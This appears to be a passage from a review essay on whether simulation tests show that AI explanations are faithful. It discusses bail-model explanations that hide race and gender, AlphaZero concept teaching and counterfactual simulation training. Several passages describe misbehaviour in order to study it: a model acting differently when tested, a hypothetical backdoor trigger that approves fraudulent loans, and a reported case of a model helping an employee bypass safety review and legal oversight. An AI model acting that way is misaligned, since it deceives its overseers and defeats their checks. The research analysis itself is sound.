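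The paper uses the term "social attribution" for the intentions people read into a model, and proposes designing the system to fit them. The model would first classify the whole text, and then a second component would look for words that lead to the same output on their own. Readers could safely treat these words as evidence, but not as everything the model considered.

### Separating the model from the task

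One way to make the observer's own answer less useful is to use a two-answer test on which the model gets half the questions right. The formula at the start of this section then gives a gain of zero, however much an explanation improves the observer's own answers. In the scanner example, the radiologist's score would fall to 50%, while someone who knew about the label would still score 100%. Balancing the test this way doesn't work if people tend to make the same mistakes as the model, as language-model simulators do.

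A balanced test can also show a gain where there would be none in ordinary use. Suppose officers correctly predict 95% of the network's correct decisions and 20% of its mistakes, and with explanations they predict 90% and 50%. On a balanced test, their score rises from 57.5% to 70%. If only 10% of real decisions are mistakes, their score in ordinary use falls from 87.5% to 86%. Researchers should report results for correct decisions and mistakes separately, so that readers can see both the loss on the first and the gain on the second. The test also needs enough mistakes. If a model is 98% accurate, finding 16 mistakes takes about 800 cases with known answers.

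Hiding familiar labels, as the HIVE study did with bird names, stops people from using what they know about the subject to apply an explanation, the way the reader did with "terrible" and "awful". It also makes the task less realistic, because loan officers don't assess "feature A" at work. When the simulator is a language model, an explanation could also raise the score just by revealing the hidden names.

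González and colleagues consider invented tasks, such as recommending food to aliens, an effective control for prior beliefs. These tasks are good for comparing formats of explanation, but they can't show whether an explanation would persuade a radiologist to take a printed label into account when predicting a model. Training a model to follow an odd rule tests whether people can set aside their own answer, but few banks would use such an inaccurate model. Arora and colleagues chose a compromise, the real but unfamiliar task of spotting fake hotel reviews, so their results may not apply to subjects people know well.

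An easier option is to ask observers for their own answer as well as their prediction. The most informative cases are when the officer would approve an applicant but correctly predicts that the network will refuse, or the reverse. This method keeps the real labels and applicants. However, answering one question may influence the answer to the other, so researchers would need to vary the order of the questions.

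Whether intuition is a confound depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the bank wants to know how well officers will predict the network at work, the test should let them use their knowledge of borrowers. That knowledge becomes a confound if the bank is testing what an explanation taught them about the network, because their own verdicts on the borrowers could account for their score. Even then, some prior knowledge is a legitimate part of understanding a model. To apply an explanation of a text classifier to new cases, people need some idea of which cases are alike, such as knowing that "awful" means much the same as "terrible".

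## Does a high simulation score show that an explanation is faithful?

Suppose officers who read the bank's explanations predict the network much better than officers who don't, and the bank has ruled out the other sources of a high score. The explanations don't leak the outputs or make the officers better judges of borrowers, so they must have taught the officers something about how the network behaves. But the reasons in the explanations may still not be the real reasons for the network's outputs.

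### Why a faithful explanation should help

Mayne and colleagues treat prediction as a test of faithfulness. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation reveals the criteria the model used.
2. Those criteria also determine the model's outputs on related inputs.
3. So a faithful explanation helps an observer predict those outputs.

The conclusion also requires that the observer can apply the criteria and did not already know them. A full list of the network's weights, for example, is faithful but would help only a computer.

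The explanation must also cover the edited input. An explanation that correctly attributes a refusal to a missed payment may still not show what the network would decide without the missed payment. A volunteer in the study by Hong and Roth had this problem with an explanation containing the words "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed one of the conditions, and the volunteer wrote that they weren't sure whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.

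A low score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Even if faithful explanations always helped people predict the model, unfaithful ones might help too.

### A false reason that predicts well

Suppose the network refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000 and ignores postcodes. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 live in the north of the city, and 475 of them earn less than $40,000. The other 500 live in the south, and only 25 of them earn less than that. The explanation "the network refuses people with northern postcodes" is false, but it gives the right prediction for 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

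The table shows what happens when a researcher edits the application of a northerner who earns $30,000.

| Edit | Network's output | Prediction from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income to $50,000 and postcode to southern | Approve | Approve |
| Income to $50,000 only | Approve | Refuse |
| Postcode to southern only | Refuse | Approve |

To expose the false explanation, a test must change one feature without changing the other. Mayne and colleagues use real records, which makes this difficult when two features nearly always go together. Few pairs of records will then differ in only one of them, so the researcher has to invent unusual applicants, which makes the test less realistic.

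Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a misleading explanation can match a model perfectly. In their example, x₁ is a feature users want a model to rely on, and x₂ is one they want it to ignore. The two are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, but the explanation says that it outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation therefore predicts every output on this data correctly while naming the wrong feature.

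A second theorem covers features that are only partly correlated. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it includes the features users want and leaves out the ones they object to. An acceptable explanation of an objectionable model exists with an error of at most

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

where L is the error of the best explanation of any kind, ε_R is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with the real one, and ε_A is the accuracy lost by allowing only acceptable explanations of that acceptable model. If each of these is 1%, the misleading explanation is wrong at most 4% of the time. The sum is small when the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the objectionable ones.

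Some false explanations pass simulation tests even when the tests include unusual edits. A bank's program might compare an applicant's income with $40,000, or it might look the income up in a stored list of every income that qualifies. Both methods give the same output for every application, so no simulation test can show which one the bank uses. The difference matters to an engineer who has to change the program, though it may not matter to an applicant.

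### Trust in a model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations would mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States to build a model that predicts who will flee or commit another crime. The model was a short set of if-then rules, so they knew its true criteria. They designed it to use race and gender, the features that 47 law students most wanted to exclude, and to ignore earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted to include.

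They then produced three explanations, also sets of rules. Forty-one of the 47 students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Outputs matched | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
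| Explanation with both | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Most misleading explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. In a follow-up with the remaining six students, who could explore different explanations of the model, only one trusted the model.

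The study measured trust and didn't ask anyone to predict the model. But someone who applied the most misleading explanation without mistakes would predict 98.2% of the outputs correctly. In a test with 32 randomly chosen defendants, that person would have a 56% chance of a perfect score.

The right edits to a defendant's data could still show that the explanation is misleading. One of the model's rules marks an African American defendant as risky if he is male and doesn't pay rent. Changing only his gender can therefore change the output, but a reader of the explanation would expect it to stay the same. However, a researcher would think to try this edit only if they already suspected that gender matters, and nothing in the explanation suggests that it does.

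### What tests of faithfulness assume

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the field's tests of faithfulness:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

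Jacovi and Goldberg place forward simulation under the model assumption. If that assumption were true, an explanation that let an observer predict every output would have to be faithful. The two income programs are a counterexample because they always agree but work differently. The prediction assumption can fail too, because a model might refuse two similar applicants for different reasons. A faithful explanation of one refusal could then mislead people about the other applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend either assumption and leave it to later work to determine whether they hold.

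They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform a task with the help of an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights never show what the model used.

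These highlights could also produce a perfect simulation score. Suppose a film-review classifier is right 80% of the time, and an observer always knows whether a review is positive. Without highlights, she predicts the true answer and matches the classifier 80% of the time. Once she has learned the pattern, she can match it every time by predicting the true answer when content words are highlighted and the opposite when punctuation is highlighted. Withholding the highlights during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues do, would remove this advantage.

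### Do other tests agree with simulation?

Sia and colleagues developed a test for natural language inference, called faithfulness-through-counterfactuals (FTC), that doesn't need an observer. It rewrites the hypothesis using the relation stated in the explanation, then checks whether the task model gives the answer that follows logically. Suppose the model predicts that a picture entails "The dog is barking at the girl", and the explanation is "The dog is an animal". The model should then also predict that the picture entails "The animal is barking at the girl".

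When the answer is contradiction, rewriting the hypothesis should change it. For example, a picture of a sleeping man contradicts the hypothesis "The man is running", and the explanation might be that sleeping is not running. The rewritten hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the model should answer that the picture entails it. The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's probabilities and the expected answer, and it can be negative.

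To compare FTC with leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), Sia and colleagues withheld information from the system that writes the explanations.

| Information the explanation was based on | LAS | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, hypothesis and label | 0.047 | 0.126 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.035 | −0.200 |
| Picture only | −0.063 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | −0.245 |

LAS scores explanations based only on the label higher than those based on all the information. FTC gives the label-only explanations its lowest score, which is more sensible. But the explanations in the top row may not be faithful either, because a separate model wrote them and its only information about the task model's decision was the label.

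In another comparison, the researchers tested how well each measure separated rewritten hypotheses on which people agreed with the task model from those on which they didn't. Versions of FTC scored between 0.58 and 0.75, and versions of LAS between 0.41 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance level. The comparison gives FTC an advantage because the task closely resembles the way FTC works. The researchers also removed items for which most people's answers differed from the logical one, and they report negative results without this filter.

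Like a simulation test, FTC can't show that an explanation describes how a model reached its answers. A model can accept "The animal is barking at the girl" because it detects barking and a girl, without using the fact that a dog is an animal, and its answers will still be consistent with the explanation.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared simulatability with other properties for highlights of single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how often the output changes when they hide the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how often it stays the same when they hide everything else. They used two datasets, two task models and three ways of scoring words, which gave 12 comparisons.

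| Property | Single words best | Word pairs best | Phrase pairs best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Sufficiency | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Simulatability | Not the usual winner | Not the usual winner | 9 of 12 |

Phrase pairs helped a trained simulator most, and they matched the words people had marked as important more closely than single words did. But they were never best on comprehensiveness, which suggests that simulatability is not a good stand-in for it.

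The simulatability result depends partly on how the simulator receives the highlights. For BERT, one of the task models, phrase pairs were best in five of six comparisons when Sun and colleagues marked them within the text, but in only two when they added the pairs at the end. The simulator also saw highlights during the test, so their position could have revealed some outputs. The two measures of faithfulness also disagree. Hiding words can produce odd inputs, so neither measure is a reliable standard for judging simulatability.

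### Is prediction the best test available?

Mayne and colleagues argue for using prediction because nobody can observe a language model's true explanation and compare it with the written one. Many existing tests add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using the hint. Others look for errors in the model's reasoning. Both kinds of test depend on weaknesses that become rarer as models improve, so they have less to measure. A prediction test still works if the model makes no mistakes. To show that such a test is needed, Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

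They acknowledge that better predictions alone don't confirm that an explanation gives the true criteria. In their results, explanations from a different model improved predictions nearly as much as the task model's own. Those explanations couldn't have reported how the task model reached its decision, but they may still have named the right criteria if both models relied on the same ones, such as glucose in a diabetes diagnosis.

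Hong and Roth take simulatability to measure how useful an explanation is. They say that explanations can improve predictions while being "post-hoc or persuasive rather than diagnostic". One of their volunteers read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of how a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Yet elsewhere they call simulatability a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. The two positions are consistent only if faithfulness means no more than making outputs predictable.

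Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different claims. If the bank says that its network's decisions depend on income and not on postcode, a simulation test can provide good evidence, provided the edits change each feature separately. But even a perfect score isn't enough to show that the bank has correctly described the steps the network takes to reach a decision. Mayne and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret a normalised gain of 100% as perfect faithfulness.

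A failed prediction can be stronger evidence than a successful one. If an explanation clearly implies that the network will approve an applicant, but the network consistently refuses her, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A correct prediction supports the explanation only to the extent that other plausible explanations imply a different decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies the model, so researchers can always find an input on which the two differ. An explanation might be faithful enough for some tasks or groups of inputs but not for others. For example, the bank could report simulation accuracy separately for edits to income, debt and postcode.

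### Testing models whose rules are known

Researchers could check how well simulation tests detect false explanations by using models whose rules they already know. The experiments with Colin and colleagues' husky network and González and colleagues' odd model came close to this, but neither compared a true explanation with a false one that predicts ordinary outputs equally well.

The bail model would suit such a comparison. One group could read its real rules and another the most misleading explanation, and both could then predict its outputs for ordinary defendants and for edited versions of them. If the groups did equally well on ordinary defendants but only the first did well when race or gender changed, the ordinary cases would be measuring usefulness, and only the edited cases would be detecting the false reasons. Researchers could then test how many edits, and what kind, are needed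 to tell the explanations apart. They could also run measures such as comprehensiveness and FTC on models with known rules to see which measures score the true explanation higher.

The two explanations would need to be about equally long and easy to apply, since people might otherwise do worse with the true one because it is harder to follow. Writing the rules directly into the model guarantees that it uses them. A network trained to follow a rule may learn a shortcut instead, so researchers would first have to check its behaviour on unusual inputs. Even if the test works for a few simple rules, it might not work for a large network, whose decisions may depend on thousands of small influences that no short explanation can fully describe.

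## Can the test be used on systems that outperform or deceive their observers?

A loan officer who knows borrowers well can predict the bank's network by giving her own verdicts. This doesn't work when the system is much better at the task than the observer. A chess beginner who picks the move she thinks best will rarely pick the one a champion program plays, so if she predicts the program well, she must have learned something. But while the loan officer already knows what a missed payment is, observers of a system that knows more than they do may have to learn the subject from the explanation before they can use it.

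### Teaching grandmasters to predict AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

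AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. From any position, the search produces one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity along these lines and looked for a vector v that separates them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

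Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and of a rejected one. The vector v represents a concept that is at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one after every move. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. The two sides of the inequality must also differ by a small margin, or v = 0 would be a solution. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

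Most vectors found this way are useless or represent ideas that people already know. To favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training, Schut and colleagues used positions on which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
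- **Novelty:** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The teachability filter is itself a simulation test with a trained student. It had a good control group of students that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. They improved much less than students that studied positions illustrating the concept.

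The test with the grandmasters had three phases. Each player first chose moves in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. The player then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally chose moves in new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the examples were the only explanation the players received. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which makes this forward simulation, although the players were trying to find the best move rather than imitate a program.

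| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, so White can give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

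The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If eight rises, three ties and two falls produce a total gain of 11 puzzles, the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures.

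The study also had no control group of players who saw AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves of any kind, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that the world's best players can learn a few carefully selected ideas, but it doesn't show that people could learn to predict AlphaZero in general.

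The low starting scores show that the grandmasters didn't already know most of the answers. But if a system is always right, predicting it is the same as solving the task, so a book about these kinds of positions by someone who had never heard of AlphaZero could have raised the scores just as much. The capability gap makes the starting scores easier to interpret, but we still can't tell whether the gain came from learning about the system or about the subject. This doesn't matter for teaching chess, but it matters a lot for finding out whether the system has a hidden flaw.

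### Using a stronger model as the observer

When experts can't learn enough to predict a system, researchers can use a strong language model as the simulator. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict much weaker models using tools that read a model's internal activity. They didn't let it edit prompts, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting the result. The tools didn't help Opus, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. So a strong observer doesn't necessarily make up for an explanation that leaves out the cause. This approach also can't be used on the strongest system, because there is no stronger model to simulate it.

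Suppose the bank buys a system that explains each decision through 300 interacting economic indicators. A strong simulator that reads these explanations predicts 95% of the decisions, and the officers predict 60%. If the simulator does worse without the explanations, the bank may conclude that they contain useful information. But an officer who can't follow them won't notice if several indicators together stand in for an applicant's religion. The bank now has to trust the simulator as well as the system. It can check the simulator's predictions against real decisions, but it can't learn from this whether the reasons behind those decisions are acceptable.

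The bank could ask the simulator to summarise the explanations in simpler terms and then test how well the officers predict the model from the summaries. If the officers' accuracy rises to 80%, the remaining 15 points roughly measure how much of the explanations they still can't use. The summaries might leave out the part about religion, so the officers would need to see pairs of applicants who differ in religion and little else.

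### Is predictability a sensible goal?

In 2016, interpretability was a bullet point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on open research problems. By 2021, as Hase and Shen (2021) describe in *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*, plans for safe AI included entire research directions on it. Prediction is an attractive way to measure progress in interpretability because an experimenter can score predictions without being able to judge the system's work. For example, a club chess player who can't tell whether a queen sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder can still easily check whether AlphaZero played it.

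Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting a model's response to an edit isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. They use prediction to evaluate explanations, which can reveal causes that nobody would have thought to test. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight. Their CHIVE system traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold", which few people would have thought to remove first. Prediction is useful in itself when running the system would be dangerous or irreversible, but then researchers can't safely check the prediction either.

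A more basic objection is that nobody can fully predict a system that outperforms them. Anyone who could predict every move AlphaZero makes could play as well as AlphaZero. But an observer may not need to predict exact outputs. A beginner can predict that AlphaZero will beat her without predicting any of its moves. Similarly, a bank might not need to predict the exact interest rate a system will set, as long as its officers can predict whether the rate would change with the applicant's religion. For advanced systems, it therefore makes more sense to test whether people can predict a few properties that matter.

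### One departure in 10,000

Those properties may include things a system does very rarely, and an average score is a poor way to detect them. Suppose the bank's system follows its explanations except on one application in 10,000, where a certain phrase in the employer's name makes it approve a fraudulent loan. The chance that a random test of n applications includes no such case is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

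For n = 7,000, the number of pairs in the study by Mayne and colleagues, the probability of missing the behaviour is 0.497, or about half. Even if the officers predicted all 7,000 decisions correctly, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that the system departs from its explanations less than about 3/7,000 of the time, or 0.04%. If the bank processes a million applications a year, that could still mean more than 400 departures. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case of the behaviour, the bank would need to test about 30,000 applications.

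Even with explanations, the simulators in that study were wrong about roughly one pair in five, or 1,400 out of 7,000. One more error would change the average by about 0.01 percentage points. Someone who read through all the errors would still have to recognise that the extra one was not an ordinary mistake.

Searching for strange behaviour first, as CHIVE does, is more promising than adding random items. Karvonen and colleagues run it on tens of thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each, and an investigation costs about $1 to $2. But a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 would appear only a few times, and the model that CHIVE uses to screen the responses might not find it odd, because a fraudulent loan that has been approved looks like any other approved loan unless someone already knows about the fraud.

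These calculations hold only if the test resembles ordinary use. If a system recognises that it is being tested and acts differently, even a perfect score on 30,000 items is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

### Rewarding explanations that predict

Besides testing a model's explanations, developers can train the model to write ones that make it easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's reasoning when it helps a simulator predict the model's answer to an edited question. They train separately on two kinds of edits.

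For the first kind, the original question contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the edit removes it. The reasoning should mention the cue's influence if, and only if, the cue changed the answer. For the second kind, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". The researchers looked for related questions that the simulator and the task model answered differently, so that the simulator would predict wrongly if it relied on its own answer.

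Each round of training has four steps:

1. The task model answers the original and the edited question.
2. The simulator sees the original question and answer, and predicts the answer to the edited question twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it.
3. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the task model rewrites it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. For cues, the rewriter has instructions to state the cue's influence openly.
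4. The task model learns to produce the successful reasoning more often and the failed reasoning less often.

The last step minimises

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

where x is the question, r⁺ and y⁺ are the successful reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ are the failed ones. (A small constant in the second logarithm keeps the calculation stable.) The weight R is 5 if the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. The simulator always knows the original answer, so reasoning that merely repeats it earns nothing extra. The 2020 training game that penalised leakage needed a separate term to discourage this.

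Accuracy is a poor measure for cues because most of them don't change the answer, so a simulator could do well by always predicting no change. Hase and Potts instead use

G-mean = √(share of changed answers detected × share of unchanged answers recognised)

which is zero for a simulator that always predicts no change.

Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets when gpt-oss-120b was the task model. Simulators that didn't see the reasoning hardly improved, so the gain came from what the model wrote. In one example, the model is asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun's mass doubled, and a planted comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model stated that this was correct. After training, it worked out that the force would only double and noted that the comment "seems wrong physically", but gave the marked answer anyway. This answer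 was still wrong, but the simulator could now tell that the model would answer differently without the comment.

Related questions were much harder. Accuracy rose by about two points at best, and on two of the four datasets it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict without its reasoning. On the other two, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. Related questions produced no gain on a fifth dataset, which consisted of general-knowledge questions.

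Hase and Potts also compared three sizes of Qwen3 on general-knowledge questions with cues that the models hadn't seen in training. The smallest (4 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) both started with a G-mean of 35%. Training raised the smallest to 61% and the largest to 70%. The largest model's greater gain is mildly encouraging for more capable systems, but it didn't clearly outperform the 30-billion-parameter version, and three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

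Training raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argue against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, even though the training included such cues. Training on cues also didn't improve results on related questions, or vice versa. Hase and Potts describe their cues as somewhat artificial and not tied to any specific danger.

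### Honest, or only suited to the simulator?

Some results suggest that the model learned a fairly general habit of reporting what influenced it. The gains carried over to new cues and, in a test with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, to three new datasets. The model's explanations also didn't cite every cue as an influence. On one dataset of entailment questions, the simulator wrongly predicted a changed answer less than 3% of the time.

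Other results suggest that the model learned what this test rewards. In one experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the edited question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. At test time, its reasoning discussed cues that weren't in the question, such as a planted comment, and it had to guess which one would appear in the edited version. Explanations like these are guesses about the test, not reports of how the model reached its answer.

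The rewriter's instructions also seem to matter a lot. The G-mean on new cues reached 81% with rewritten reasoning, but levelled off at about 67% when training used only the reward for correct predictions, with eight attempts per question. So the more general habit came partly from examples that openly admit the cue's influence.

The reward can change the behaviour the model is supposed to explain. Reasoning about a cue usually helps the simulator only when the cue has changed the answer, so a model can earn more reward by letting cues change its answers more often. Hase and Potts warn that a weight above 5 can have this effect. They chose 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in the larger models.

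Even when the trained reasoning is accurate, it may not show how the model decided before training. The reasoning comes before the answer, so a model that learns to write "I will defer to the professor" may then defer because it has written this. The explanation becomes more faithful partly because the model has changed. This may be good for people who will use the trained model, but it doesn't help explain why the original model followed the professor.

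The same reward could also reinforce a false explanation. If "northern postcode" predicts the answers to the training edits as well as "low income" does, both explanations earn the same reward. A deceptive system could earn full reward by behaving as it says on every training edit, and still depart from its explanations on the one application in 10,000 that contains the phrase. Hase and Potts used only language models as simulators, so their results don't show whether people would predict the trained model better. Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models to explain their own behaviour, so such explanations are worth testing on more than one observer.

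Researchers could study this with a model that has a known, rarely triggered rule. They would train it to explain its behavior on input edits that never involve the trigger, then show it inputs that contain the trigger and check whether its explanations mention the rule. People and a simulator from a different model family, none of them involved in the training, would use the explanations to predict how the model responds to edits. If they could predict what happens when the trigger is removed, the model would have learned to report an influence it was never rewarded for mentioning. Success only on the kinds of edits used in training would mean that the explanations were tailored to the test.
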